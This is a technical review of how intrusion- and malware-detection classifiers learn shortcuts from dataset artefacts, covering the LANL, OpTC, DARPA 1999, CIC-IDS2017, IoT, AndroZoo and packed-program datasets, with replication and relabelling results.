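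Another experiment in the 2021 paper fits this explanation. The researchers altered 300 malicious sessions to see whether an attacker could evade the model. They changed the time of day, the session length and the gaps between sessions, but generally left the three averages unchanged. The detection rate stayed steady as the changes grew larger, though it was about 2% lower when the researchers also removed the original 300 sessions from the training data. They concluded that the model was robust, but a model that recognised hosts by their averages would have produced the same result.

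### Results on an unseen attack host

A more direct check is to test the model on an attack host that was not in the training data. Bai and colleagues (2019) trained their model on 75% of the data, which included attacks from three of the four hosts, and tested it on the rest, which also included attacks from the fourth. Their model reached an F1 of 0.914 and an average precision of 0.95, while the model by Kaiafas and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.675.

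The gap suggests that the older model depended more on familiar hosts. However, the researchers describe the fourth host as an additional source, so the test set may also have contained attacks from the other three, and the F1 score covers all of them together. Larroche later pointed out that nearly all the attacks come from a single host. If that host was in the training data, the unseen host contributed only a few attacks to the test, and an F1 of 0.914 is weak evidence that they were detected.

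The 2021 paper also tests whether a classifier can detect attacks from hosts it has not seen. The researchers trained a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) on the account, source, destination, session length and timestamp. The model found 74.10% of the attacks in ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a different tenth of the data. It found none when the attacks in the test set came only from hosts absent from training.

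That is what one would expect from a model that has memorised hosts, but the result rests on very few attacks. The random forest missed every attack and still had an accuracy of 99.96%, so attacks made up at most about 0.04% of the test set. That would be at most about 25 attacks even if the test set were as large as the whole dataset. The researchers report no result on this test for the model they recommend, which uses the host averages.

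### What the repair may have added

Bai and colleagues knew that four attack hosts were too few. They considered spreading the attacks over more hosts, but decided against it to keep the attacks authentic. Their published algorithm randomly swaps each attack host for exactly one other host. This solved the problem of mismatched codes, but the attacks in the new dataset are still concentrated in four hosts.

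The repair may also have introduced new clues to the label, although this is inferred from the published method and neither paper tests for it. The clearest candidate is session length, which comes from real logs for benign sessions and from a random number generator for malicious ones. The researchers argue that drawing the malicious lengths from a distribution with the benign mean and spread makes the task harder by bringing the two classes closer together. But distributions with the same mean and spread can still have very different shapes.

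In an invented example, most benign sessions are short and a few last all day, with a mean of one hour and a standard deviation of two hours. About 31% of draws from a normal distribution with those values are negative. No real session has a negative length, so a model could identify almost a third of the attacks by that sign alone. The published algorithm has no step that removes negative values. Whether it produced any depends on how widely the real session lengths varied.

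The host averages would carry the same clue. If one host is the source of about 700 malicious sessions with random lengths, their average length will almost certainly be close to the overall mean, because its standard error is only 4% of the standard deviation. Averages for ordinary hosts, with a handful of sessions each, would vary much more.

The timestamps may also be a problem. The red-team logons and the benign sessions come from different periods, and neither dataset gives the real dates. The researchers inferred the weekends in the benign data from the two quietest days of each week, then inserted the attacks without adjusting their times. A red-team logon made on a Tuesday morning could therefore appear on a Sunday night. The model used both the weekday and the time of day as features.

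The researchers could test the first suspicion by drawing new lengths for a random sample of benign sessions and training a model to tell these sessions from the untouched ones. If the model succeeded, that would show the artificial lengths are recognisable without any attack in the data.

### One intrusion from one host

Larroche reports that almost all the labelled logons in LANL come from just one of the four source hosts, C17693. Because these logons also belong to a single intrusion, he concludes that they should not be split into training and test sets for a supervised model. A defender has no use for a model that must learn from the first half of an intrusion to detect the second half.

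Splitting the data by time is usually good practice, but it does not solve this problem. The detector MLTracer was trained on the first 12 days and tested on the next 18, and the same intruder was active in both periods. *Designing a Reliable Lateral Movement Detector Using a Graph Foundation Model* (Larroche, 2025) also notes that many of the red team's movements between the same two hosts recur at different times. A supervised model may therefore be tested on connections it has already seen labelled "malicious" in training. Keeping C17693 out of training would prevent this, but would leave almost no attacks to learn from.

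Larroche recommends LANL only for detectors that learn without labels or were trained on another dataset. Even then, the score measures performance on only one intrusion. He points out that a detector that finds half the labelled logons has not missed half of all intrusions, since a few alerts may be enough for an analyst to uncover the rest. Equally, a detector that finds all 702 logons has succeeded against only one intruder, perhaps only because C17693 behaved oddly.

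### Why an NTLM filter makes the task easier

Some preprocessing choices make LANL easier even for a detector trained without labels. Windows computers can authenticate users with several protocols, including NTLM and Kerberos, and the red team's logons use NTLM. Three of the six detectors that Larroche surveyed (Euler, Argus and Jbeil) kept only NTLM logons, which removed many benign records and none of the attacks.

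A hypothetical network has 1,000,000 benign logons, 50,000 of which use NTLM, and ten malicious logons, all of which use NTLM. A detector finds eight of the ten malicious logons and raises a false alarm on 1% of benign logons, regardless of protocol. On the full data, it produces 10,000 false alarms, so its precision is 8/10,008, or 0.08%. On the NTLM logons alone, the same detector produces 500 false alarms, so its precision is 8/508, or 1.6%, about twenty times higher.

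The Argus paper justified the filter by arguing that the other records were unrelated to user authentication. Larroche called this factually incorrect in 2025, because many users authenticate with Kerberos. Attackers can also use Kerberos for lateral movement, so a defender who watched only NTLM could miss them. The filter works well on LANL because the red team used NTLM, which a defender would not know in advance.

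Other detectors used similar shortcuts in preparing the test data. Pikachu removed a random selection of the accounts that the red team had not compromised, which reduces the number of possible false alarms. Argus used only the first 14 days of data and left out the other 44, including the 28 days after the red-team exercise, when every alert would have counted as a false alarm.

### How researchers label OpTC

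OpTC has a different weakness. DARPA released it in 2020 with system logs from only half of its 1,000 workstations. The first six days contain only benign activity, and each of the last three contains one attack scenario. The dataset's description, *Operationally Transparent Cyber (OpTC)*, says the attackers compromised randomly chosen machines and used them to attack others. The admin role is therefore less likely to be linked to the label than in an exercise where the attackers choose which machines to attack from.

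DARPA supplied a report on each scenario with some host names, IP addresses and process numbers, but it did not label individual events, so researchers have to find the matching records themselves. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that the times in the report often differ from those in the logs by several seconds, so the matches were checked by hand. The logs also contain errors in event identifiers and other properties. *Corrected version of the DARPA OpTC dataset*, by Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud, is a partly corrected replacement for the original.

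Many researchers have used host-based labelling to avoid this work. Bouček and Husák, in *Replication* (2025), describe the version used for Euler, in which everything from a machine's address counts as malicious from the time an attack on it succeeds until midnight. Larroche compares this method with two others.

| Labelling method | Malicious flows | Flows labelled as lateral movement |
|---|---|---|
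| Host-based | About 25,000 | About 25,000 |
| Process-based | 563 | 15 |
| Larroche's | 1,359 | 249 |

Process-based labelling marks flows as malicious if they come from programs that the red team is known to have run, or from any other programs that those programs started. It avoids labelling a host's ordinary traffic as malicious, but it misses some attacks. If the source host has no system logs, nobody can trace its flows to a program. When an attacker uses Windows Management Instrumentation, a built-in Windows service opens the connection, so the flow appears to come from a legitimate program. Larroche started with process-based labels from Majorczyk and colleagues, compared them with the red team's report and then searched the logs by hand for flows that the labels had missed.

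Larroche's counts give a rough idea of how much a model can gain from recognising hosts under host-based labelling. Suppose a program had only a list of the machines the red team had compromised, and flagged everything those machines sent until midnight. It would have perfect precision and recall under host-based labelling. If the 25,000 flows include all 1,359 that Larroche labelled as malicious, its precision under his labels would be about 5%, or about 1% for lateral movement alone.

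Even careful manual labels can be revised. In his 2025 paper, Larroche labelled 626 connections in OpTC as lateral movement, compared with 21,731 under host-based labelling. A year later he counted 249 lateral movement flows and put other malicious activity, such as network scanning, in a separate category.

### Pikachu, Euler and Argus under stricter conditions

Larroche then retested three widely cited detectors. Pikachu, Euler and Argus all learn which connections between hosts are normal and give high scores to any that seem unlikely. The table compares the results their developers reported with Larroche's, on a scale from 0 to 100. The OpTC figures cover all malicious flows.

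| Dataset | Detector | AUC, reported | AUC, retested | AP, reported | AP, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANL | Pikachu | 94 | 78.28 | Not reported | 0.00 |
| LANL | Euler | 99.12 | 97.97 | 5.23 | 0.02 |
| LANL | Argus | 99.83 | 98.44 | 32.27 | 0.09 |
| OpTC | Pikachu | 99 | 86.02 | Not reported | 0.52 |
| OpTC | Euler | 88.8 | 84.31 | 8.8 | 0.51 |
| OpTC | Argus | 99.7 | 79.75 | 80.74 | 3.36 |

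On LANL, Argus's AUC barely changed while its average precision fell from 32.27 to 0.09. Even with an AUC of 98.44, an attack scores lower, on average, than 1.56% of the about 370 million benign logons, which is more than five million logons.

The ranking of the detectors also changed on OpTC. Argus had seemed far better than the others, but in the new test it had the lowest AUC and only a small lead in average precision.

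The drops in this table do not measure how much the detectors had memorised hosts, because Larroche changed several things at once. On LANL, he included all protocols and accounts and the full period after the first 41 hours. On OpTC, he changed the labels and removed both duplicate records and flows to and from external addresses. He also scored every event separately, whereas the evaluations of Euler and Argus had merged all events between the same two hosts in a given time window.

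Some of the fall in average precision comes from the rarity of attacks in Larroche's version of OpTC. In the version used for Argus, 21,731 of about 10.1 million flows were malicious, or 0.22%. In Larroche's, the figure is 1,354 of about 36.2 million after he removed duplicates, or 0.004%, which is nearly 60 times lower. That difference would sharply reduce average precision even if the detector ranked attacks as well as before. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Argus's AUC also fell by 20 points on OpTC, and AUC does not depend on how rare attacks are.

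The detectors are also unsupervised and train on the period before the first attack, so they cannot have learned that C17693 is malicious. Host identity can still affect their scores. If a detector gives a high score to all traffic from one compromised machine because that machine is unusual, host-based labelling counts every resulting alert as correct.

In the 2025 paper, Larroche ran Argus on OpTC with the original settings, and he describes the labelling as the main difference from the published evaluation. Average precision fell from the reported 80.74 to 2.4, and AUC fell from 99.7 to 93. The labelling probably accounts for most of the gap, but it may not account for all of it because he also restricted the data to internal flows.

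The 2026 paper scores the same detectors on the same OpTC events under two sets of labels. Argus has an AUC of 79.75 when all malicious flows count as positives, but 43.23, worse than guessing, when only lateral movement does. Under the lateral movement labels, Pikachu and Euler fall to 50.74 and 52.90, and no detector's average precision exceeds 0.01. Larroche attributes the gap to other malicious activity, such as network scanning, which is noisier and easier to detect. His results suggest that detectors built to find lateral movement were mostly detecting this other activity in OpTC.

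### An independent replication

Bouček and Husák tried to reproduce the published results for Pikachu, Euler and Jbeil. On LANL, they largely succeeded with Pikachu, whose AUC was 0.952 (0.94 reported), and Euler, whose AUC was 0.987 (0.991 reported). But they prepared the data as the developers had, which for Pikachu meant removing benign accounts at random until there were 20 for every compromised one.

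Their result helps explain Pikachu's drop in Larroche's test, because he used their corrected version of the code. Pikachu's AUC was 0.952 with most benign accounts removed and 0.783 with all of them included. The two tests also differ in other settings, but the comparison makes faulty code an unlikely explanation for the drop.

On OpTC, Bouček and Husák could not reproduce the results even with host-based labels. Pikachu's AUC was 0.776 instead of 0.99, and Euler's was 0.654 instead of 0.882. They suspect that the developers had prepared the data differently. Euler's developers told them that they had lost the version of the code used for the article when a hard disk failed. In the sample data supplied with Pikachu, Bouček and Husák found a "benign" label on a flow from a compromised machine to the attackers' control server.

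Bouček and Husák found a more basic fault in Jbeil. Its published evaluation code never uses the attack labels. It tests whether the model can distinguish real connections from invented ones, rather than attacks from normal activity. Running this code gave them scores close to the published ones. When they used the attack labels on LANL, recall fell from 99.22% to 53.60% and precision from 98.93% to 0.025%, even though they had put about half the attacks in the training and validation data. They could not establish which code had produced the published figures, because Jbeil's developers did not reply to their emails.

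## Shortcuts left by the recording of network traffic

Many public datasets for detecting network attacks come from test networks, where researchers run attacks on purpose and record the traffic. They know when each attack took place, but the test set-up also affects what the records contain. For example, a laboratory might connect thirty cameras and sensors to one router, record ordinary traffic on Monday, flood a camera with connection requests from a laptop on Tuesday, and guess passwords from the same laptop on Wednesday. Every attack record would then contain the laptop's address, a timestamp from Tuesday or Wednesday, the fixed port that the attack tool targets, and packet settings typical of the laptop's operating system. A model could use any of these to separate the attacks from Monday's traffic. If the address is removed, the model can often use the time or the port instead.

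### Packet fields in the 1999 DARPA data

An early case is the dataset that MIT Lincoln Laboratory produced for DARPA in 1999. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes a test bed that emulated a small government site. It supplied three weeks of training data and two weeks of test data. The ordinary traffic was synthetic, and the laboratory launched more than 200 instances of 58 attack types.

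*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) found that detectors succeeded on this data partly because of how the traffic was simulated. One example is the time to live (TTL), a counter that each router lowers by one. Hostile packets had a TTL one lower than the background traffic. Mahoney and Chan believe this happened because the laboratory generated attacks and background traffic on different physical machines, even when both used the same IP address. Seven unrelated attacks had TTL values of 253 or 126, which never appeared in the training traffic. A detector that had learned the normal values could flag these attacks without any information about what they did.

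To show how easy the task was, Mahoney and Chan built a detector that "could not possibly work". It reads a single byte of each packet that opens an incoming TCP connection. During training on attack-free traffic, it records which of the 256 possible values occur. It then raises an alarm at any new value, unless another anomaly occurred in the past minute. It detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms when it read the third byte of the source IP address, and 24 attacks with four false alarms when it read the TTL byte. The four best systems in the 1999 evaluation had detected 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed for, with up to 100 false alarms allowed.

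The trick worked because the simulated traffic was far too regular. Mahoney and Chan compared it with traffic from a university department's server.

| Number of different values | Simulated traffic | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of outside clients | 29 | 24,924 |
| TTL | 9 | 177 |
| First four bytes of TCP options | 1 | 103 |
| TCP window size | 7 | 523 |
| Browser or crawler named in web requests | 5 | 807 |

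The training data contained only 29 client addresses, so attacks on public web and mail servers could be identified by their unfamiliar addresses. Real servers of this kind receive connections from unfamiliar addresses all day. Some attacks were also unrealistic. The laboratory's imitation of a flood attack called smurf contained checksum errors that a real one should not produce.

Mahoney and Chan then mixed the real traffic into both the training and test data, so that any value found in either source counted as normal. The detector that used the third address byte now found nothing. The TTL version found five attacks and raised 43 false alarms.

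Mahoney and Chan also tested five more serious detectors and judged whether each detection had a plausible connection to the attack. For LERAD, which learns rules about TCP connections, 49 of 87 detections were plausible on the simulated data, and 25 of 30 were plausible on the data mixed with real traffic. The share rose from 56% to 83%, but the number of plausible detections fell by about half, so adding real traffic did more than remove artefacts. Mahoney and Chan call their criteria "somewhat subjective". Their real traffic also came from only one server and contained some attacks.

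### Labelling and flow errors in CIC-IDS2017

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity released CIC-IDS2017 to address problems in older datasets. It has more than 2.8 million flows in 15 classes. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) audited the dataset and rebuilt it from the original packets.

The dataset's builders labelled a flow as an attack if it passed between an attacker and a victim during a given time window, without checking what the flow contained. The published files include the addresses and timestamp, so a model that uses them can learn the labelling rule itself.

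Many of the flows labelled as attacks contained no attack. In the botnet class, for example, infected machines tried to contact their control server, which rejected two out of three attempts. Engelen and colleagues created a separate category, "attempted", and moved flows into it if the attacker had sent no data. This reduced the web password-guessing class from 1,365 flows to 151, and the cross-site scripting class from 679 to 27.

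CICFlowMeter, the program that groups packets into flows, also had a fault. A TCP connection ends only when both sides have sent a FIN packet, but CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first one. The remaining packets became a separate flow with the same label. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset. Their header lengths and window sizes varied between attack classes because of the tools used, and a random forest learned to recognise the classes from these differences. Engelen and colleagues published a corrected version of CICFlowMeter that no longer ends a flow after a single FIN packet.

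The random forest had also learned to recognise botnet traffic by its reset (RST) packets, which are a sign of failed connections. The table shows the random forest's results for botnet traffic.

| Version of the dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Flow errors corrected | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Empty attack flows also moved | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

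Overall accuracy was 0.99 for all three versions, so it gave no hint of the problem.

Some of the improvement in the last row of the table may come from the new labels and not from better recognition of bots. For these experiments, Engelen and colleagues counted the "attempted" flows as benign, so the model had to separate a bot's successful connections from its rejected ones. RST packets distinguish the two almost by definition, and Engelen and colleagues report that the absence of these packets became an important sign of botnet traffic.

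The results for Slowhttptest, an attack that keeps a web server busy by sending requests in small pieces, are more convincing. After the correction, the random forest began to use the time between packets, which reflects how the attack works, but its F1 hardly changed, rising from 0.98 to 0.99.

Relabeling could not fix every class. The tool for the DoS Hulk denial-of-service attack was supposed to keep connections open, but it sent requests for the server to close them, which made the attack ineffective. The corrected dataset still has 158,469 flows labeled DoS Hulk, more than a third of its attack flows.

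*Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) extended the audit to the successor dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The accompanying *CNS2022 Code* relabels both datasets and repeats the benchmarks on flows from the corrected CICFlowMeter. According to *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu), the two audits found systematic construction errors and labels that depended on attackers' addresses and recording times. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) examines seven widely cited datasets by hand and argues that the design decisions behind such data are rarely audited.

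### Fields that identify a session

Even without the addresses, other fields can identify a particular connection. Kostas, Just and Lones (2024), in *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalisation*, studied detectors that classify each packet separately. Ten of the 68 studies in their literature review used such features, and several of these reported accuracy above 99%. They identify several fields that can leak the label:

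- **Port numbers** stay the same in every packet of a connection.
- **The IP identification number** may rise by one with each packet.
- **TCP sequence and acknowledgement numbers** are specific to a session.
- **The checksum** depends partly on the source and destination addresses, so it retains some information about them after their deletion.

Suppose an attack session has packets numbered 5,001 to 5,010, and a random split puts packet 5,004 in the test set and the other nine in the training set. A decision tree can learn from those nine that packets in this range are malicious, and so classify the test packet correctly. Any field that changes gradually within a session allows the same shortcut.

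Kostas and colleagues trained decision trees on one identifying field at a time, using IoT-NID, a dataset that stores each run of an attack as a separate session. In one test they merged two sessions and used cross-validation, and in the other they trained on the first session and tested on the second. Most fields worked better when the sessions were merged, but the destination port worked well in both tests for Telnet password guessing and HTTP flooding. The trees that used it were very simple, which Kostas and colleagues take as a sign that the data were too easy.

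These results for single features show that even packet size or a timestamp could be enough to classify traffic in such data. Kitsune is another public dataset, and Mirai is malware that infects connected devices.

| Attack | Feature | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDP flood (IoT-NID) | Packet size | Cross-validation within session 2 | 1.000 |
| UDP flood (IoT-NID) | Packet size | Trained on session 2, tested on session 4 | 1.000 |
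| UDP flood (IoT-NID) | Packet size | Trained on session 2, tested on session 3 | 0.032 |
| Mirai (Kitsune) | Timestamp | Cross-validation | 0.997 |
| Video injection (Kitsune) | Timestamp | Cross-validation | 0.988 |
| Video injection (Kitsune) | Packet size | Cross-validation | 0.959 |

Sessions 2 and 4 of the UDP flood had similar packet sizes, while those in session 3 were different. On session 3, recall averaged over the two classes was 0.5, so the tree apparently put every packet in the class that made up only 3.2% of the session. A new session is therefore a weak test if it resembles the training session.

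The Mirai recording is benign up to a certain moment and malicious afterwards, so a timestamp is almost enough to classify the traffic. In the last row, the tree's 95.9% accuracy again comes with an average recall of 0.5, which is no better than always choosing the more common class.

These experiments show that a single field can produce a high score, but they do not show that the ten published detectors relied on one. For several of those detectors, Kostas and colleagues infer leakage because the papers do not mention removing the identifying fields or keeping sessions together.

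### Roy and Minu's comparison of feature sets

Roy and Minu (September 2026) tested several of these artefacts on CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a recent dataset from an Internet of Things test network. It has 3,617,388 flows, of which 741,907 are attacks. The flows come from 126 recordings of seven attack categories and from a separate collection of 849,395 benign flows.

Across six of the seven attack categories, a single address sent 677,429 of the 680,865 attack flows, or 99.50%. The seventh category is ARP spoofing, a man-in-the-middle attack in which the attacker reroutes other devices' traffic through its own machine. Nearly all of its flows came from 30 victim devices and the network's data hub. The separate benign traffic was recorded first, and each attack category was recorded in its own time window on later days.

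Roy and Minu compared four sets of features:

- **All features** (75) comprise 55 measures of a flow's behaviour, such as its duration and packet sizes, plus two ports, 12 application and protocol fields and six host identifiers. Despite the name, this set has no timestamps.
- **Without host identifiers** (69) leaves out the IP addresses, hardware addresses and manufacturer codes.
- **Behaviour only** (55) also leaves out the ports and the application and protocol fields.
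- **Behaviour and timestamps** (61) adds six absolute timestamps to the behaviour features.

Roy and Minu trained four types of model: LightGBM (a boosted ensemble of decision trees), a random forest, a neural network and a linear classifier. For the main test, they put 80% of each category's recordings in the training set and the rest in the test set, and repeated this with three random seeds. The separate benign flows aren't assigned to recordings, so Roy and Minu split these flows 80/20 as a group of their own.

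The table gives the macro-F1 and its standard deviation across seeds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign flows. All figures are percentages.

| Model | All features | Without host identifiers | Behaviour only | Behaviour and timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 88.36 ± 6.42 | 88.07 ± 6.50 | 92.58 ± 8.18 | 99.28 ± 0.42 |
| Random forest | 89.11 ± 6.49 | 89.09 ± 6.48 | 92.59 ± 8.18 | 97.37 ± 1.17 |
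| Neural network | 88.66 ± 6.42 | 88.65 ± 6.43 | 92.55 ± 8.18 | 84.07 ± 13.03 |
| Linear classifier | 89.86 ± 6.42 | 89.33 ± 6.45 | 90.62 ± 7.00 | 90.62 ± 7.00 |

Deleting the host identifiers changed LightGBM's score by 0.29 points and no model's score by more than 0.53. This shows that retrained models could do without the addresses, but the original models may still have used them. The remaining fields include ports, the name of the client software and a client fingerprint, any of which might point to the same machine or tool.

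Macro-F1 rose only when Roy and Minu also removed the port, application and protocol fields. They conclude that these fields had made the models overfit to the test network. Because they removed all 14 fields together, the result does not show which ones were responsible.

LightGBM's gain of 4.2 points is also uncertain, since it is only about half the standard deviation across seeds. Scores of 97.3, 97.3 and 83.1, for example, would give the reported mean of 92.58 and deviation of 8.18. The gain might still be consistent within each split, but the published averages are not enough to tell.

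LightGBM, the random forest and the neural network have almost the same mean and the same deviation on behaviour features. This suggests that the choice of test recordings mattered much more than the choice of model. A likely reason is that the mix of attacks differs between recordings. With behaviour features, LightGBM detected more than 99.9% of the denial-of-service, network-scanning and SQL-injection flows, but only 35.66% of the ARP spoofing flows. If a test set contained few denial-of-service flows, ARP spoofing would make up more of its attacks and lower the score.

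### Why the timestamp shortcut survived a split by recording

Splitting the data by recording puts each recording entirely in the training set or the test set, but recordings from the same period can still be divided between the two. Suppose a laboratory made three recordings of an attack on Tuesday, at 10:00, 10:20 and 10:40, and the 10:20 recording is in the test set. A model trained on the other two can learn that attacks happen on Tuesday between 10:00 and 11:00, a pattern that also holds for the test recording.

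Decision trees are well suited to exploiting timestamps. A tree can use two thresholds to isolate a time window, which excludes all the separately recorded benign traffic, and then sort the remaining flows by behaviour. When Roy and Minu added timestamps, LightGBM's recall for ARP spoofing rose from 35.66% to 99.50%. The improvement in this weak category probably also explains why the deviation across seeds fell to 0.42, since the mix of attacks in the test set no longer mattered much. A developer could easily mistake such steady results for evidence of a reliable model.

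The other models benefited less. Recall for ARP spoofing reached 65.72% with the neural network and 47.59% with the random forest. It stayed at 35.48% with the linear classifier, which can score later traffic as more or less suspicious than earlier traffic but cannot single out a time window in the middle.

The neural network's overall score fell because its recall for denial-of-service attacks dropped from 99.89% to 72.52%, with a standard deviation of 47.57. Those figures would fit nearly perfect recall on two splits and about 18% on one.

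No split of this dataset can fully solve the problem, because each attack category has its own time window, and holding out a window would also remove its category from training. Roy and Minu recommend deleting absolute timestamps as well as splitting by recording.

### What random splitting changed

Roy and Minu also trained LightGBM on a conventional random split of the flows.

| Features | Attack recall, split by recording | Attack recall, random split | Change in recall (points) | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
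|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 80.60% | 93.49% | +12.89 | −0.37 |
| Without host identifiers | 79.65% | 93.65% | +14.00 | −0.07 |
| Behaviour only | 89.25% | 94.45% | +5.19 | −3.93 |
| Behaviour and timestamps | 99.86% | 99.42% | −0.45 | +0.29 |

Random splitting raised attack recall by up to 14 points, but macro-F1 fell slightly or stayed about the same in three of the four cases and dropped by almost four points in the other. More false alarms offset the gain in recall. With behaviour features, precision fell from 86.78% to 73.44%.

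Roy and Minu attribute the higher recall to models that memorised the traffic of particular sessions. But a model that had memorised a session should also recognise its benign flows, which would reduce false alarms. The two kinds of split also test the model on different mixes of attacks, which may explain much of the difference.

For the behaviour features, the mix of attacks could account for the entire rise of 5.19 points. In the split by recording, LightGBM's recall was 99.94% for denial of service, 35.66% for ARP spoofing and 0% for DNS beaconing. Weighting the reported recall for all seven attack categories by their number of flows in the full dataset gives an overall recall of 94.4%. The random split, which roughly keeps the dataset's mix of attacks, gave 94.45%.

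Roy and Minu do not publish the figures needed to repeat this calculation for the two larger feature sets, so the 14-point rise may also overstate the effect of leakage. A cleaner experiment would keep the test flows fixed and change only whether the training set contains other flows from the same recordings.

### The fall in DNS beaconing recall

In DNS beaconing, an infected device contacts its control server through regular DNS queries, which look like ordinary lookups of website addresses. The dataset has 1,611 beacon flows in recordings that contain more than a million flows. LightGBM, the random forest and the neural network each detected 27.78% of the beacons in the test sets (standard deviation 4.81) when they used all features, and none when they used only behaviour features.

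Roy and Minu attribute this to the models having memorised the attacker's address. But the behaviour set also lacks the two ports and the 12 application and protocol fields, any of which could have helped identify DNS traffic. The recall for the set without host identifiers would show whether the addresses were responsible, but the published tables do not include it.

Other figures make the explanation doubtful. If the beacons came from the main attack address and the models had memorised it, recall should have been much higher than 28%. The beacons may also have come from other addresses, which account for 0.5% of attack flows. That is 3,436 flows, more than twice the number of beacons.

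The result may also depend on very few flows. Recalls of 25%, 25% and 33.3% on the three splits would give exactly the reported mean and deviation. Such simple fractions, identical for three different models, would be unsurprising if each test set had only a few beacons, such as four with one detected. In that case, the fall to 0% would mean the models missed only a few more flows. Roy and Minu do not report the number of beacons in each test set.

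They conclude that detecting beacons requires a model that looks at many flows over time. That is plausible whatever caused the fall, because a single beacon is a small packet to the usual DNS port, and repetition sets beacons apart. But they did not build or test such a detector.

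## Shortcuts in malware, system-activity and prompt-injection classifiers

Classifiers can learn shortcuts even from data that contain no host names or network addresses. Developers often collect malicious examples from one source and benign examples from another, so a model can learn to recognise the source. A single word or web address may also be far more common in one class than in the other.

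### Android apps from different stores

Many Android malware researchers use AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps from 18 sources, including Google Play and several Chinese app stores. Arp and colleagues found that about 80% of its apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps flagged by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese stores. A classifier developer who ignores this will probably take most benign apps from Google Play and most malware from Chinese stores.

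To measure the effect, they built two datasets with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. The first, D1, adds 1,000 malicious apps from the Chinese stores Anzhi and AppChina. The second, D2, adds 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play, so the store no longer reveals the label. At least ten scanners had flagged each malicious app.

They trained a linear classifier on each dataset with two sets of features, Drebin and Opseqs. Drebin features include the permissions an app requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses in its code. Opseqs features are sequences of low-level instructions from the code.

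| Measure | Drebin, D1 | Drebin, D2 | Opseqs, D1 | Opseqs, D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |
| F1 | 0.970 | 0.886 | 0.851 | 0.722 |

With Drebin, recall was 11.8 points lower on D2, so the share of malware the classifier missed rose from 3.6% to 15.4%. Recall was 14.9 points lower with Opseqs. Accuracy hardly changed, because ten of every eleven apps are benign.

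The web address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a benign app. Apps from Google Play may contain it because they link to their own store page, for example to ask for a rating, but a malicious app on Google Play can contain the same link. Deleting this feature alone would probably not solve the problem, since Opseqs contains no web addresses and its recall was also lower on D2.

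The store may not explain the whole difference, because malware that got past Google's checks could be harder to detect for other reasons. The experiment may also understate the harm, because Arp and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each dataset. The D2 classifier was trained on Google Play malware, while a classifier trained on D1 would have to detect such malware in use without having been trained on any. They do not report how many of these apps the D1 classifier would detect.

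### Packed programs

A packer compresses or encrypts a program, which restores its original code when it runs. Malware authors use packers to hide code from scanners, and software companies use them to protect their products from copying. In *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) examined a security vendor's data in which about 75% of malicious files and up to 50% of benign files were packed. At those rates, packing would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, making it weak evidence of malice.

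Researchers tested whether classifiers that inspect Windows programs without running them learn to recognise packing instead of malware. Their main model was a random forest with 56,543 features, and other types of model gave similar results. When they trained it on unpacked benign programs and packed malware, its false positive rate was 2.64% on new unpacked programs and 23.40% on packed benign programs.

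For tighter control, the researchers packed the programs themselves with nine different packers. A classifier trained to identify the packer achieved 99.99% precision and recall for each one. They then trained a malware classifier on benign programs packed with four of the packers and malicious programs packed with the other five. When they swapped the two groups of packers for the test, accuracy ranged from 0.01% to 12.57%, depending on which packers were in each group. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the classifier was using the packer to assign the label.

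In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on unpacked benign programs and packed malware from all nine packers. It flagged 99.76% of packed benign programs. The rate in the earlier experiment was much lower, at 23.40%, probably because benign and malicious programs collected from real users tend to use different packers. When the researchers also packed all the benign training programs and spread both classes evenly across the packers, the rate fell to 16.03%.

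### What a classifier can use after packing

The classifier could have achieved the lower false positive rate without learning malicious behaviour, because packers often leave parts of a file unchanged, and these parts can differ between benign and malicious files for reasons unrelated to malice. One of the most useful features was the header of a CAB file, a compressed archive stored inside some programs. In the laboratory data, it occurred in 28,765 benign files and only 2,428 malicious ones.

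Aghakhani and colleagues also wrote a packer that encrypts the entire program, which should leave almost nothing for a classifier to use, but accuracy was still 72.67%. The classifier relied on file size and on entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look, because the benign programs in the dataset were larger. Accuracy fell to 56.85% without these two features. It fell to 50%, the level of guessing, only after the researchers also repeated feature selection on a balanced dataset.

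Packers absent from training caused further errors. The researchers left each of the nine packers out of training in turn and tested the classifier on programs packed with it. The false positive rate was between 5% and 17% for six packers, 44% for tElock, 47% for PECompact and 83% for kkrunchy. Malware writers also often write their own packers, and a classifier trained on all nine missed about 42% of the packed malware collected from real users.

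Commercial scanners had similar problems. The researchers packed 613 programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10 with the commercial packer Themida and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many scanners. More than ten scanners flagged 564 of the programs. Packed Windows system files are unusual, so flagging them might be reasonable, and the result may overstate the false alarms on ordinary commercial software.

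Comparing benign and malicious programs that use the same packer avoids most of this difficulty. One machine-learning scanner flagged 81.48% of the benign programs packed with PELock and 81.68% of the malicious ones, so its alerts provided almost no information about whether a PELock-packed program was malicious.

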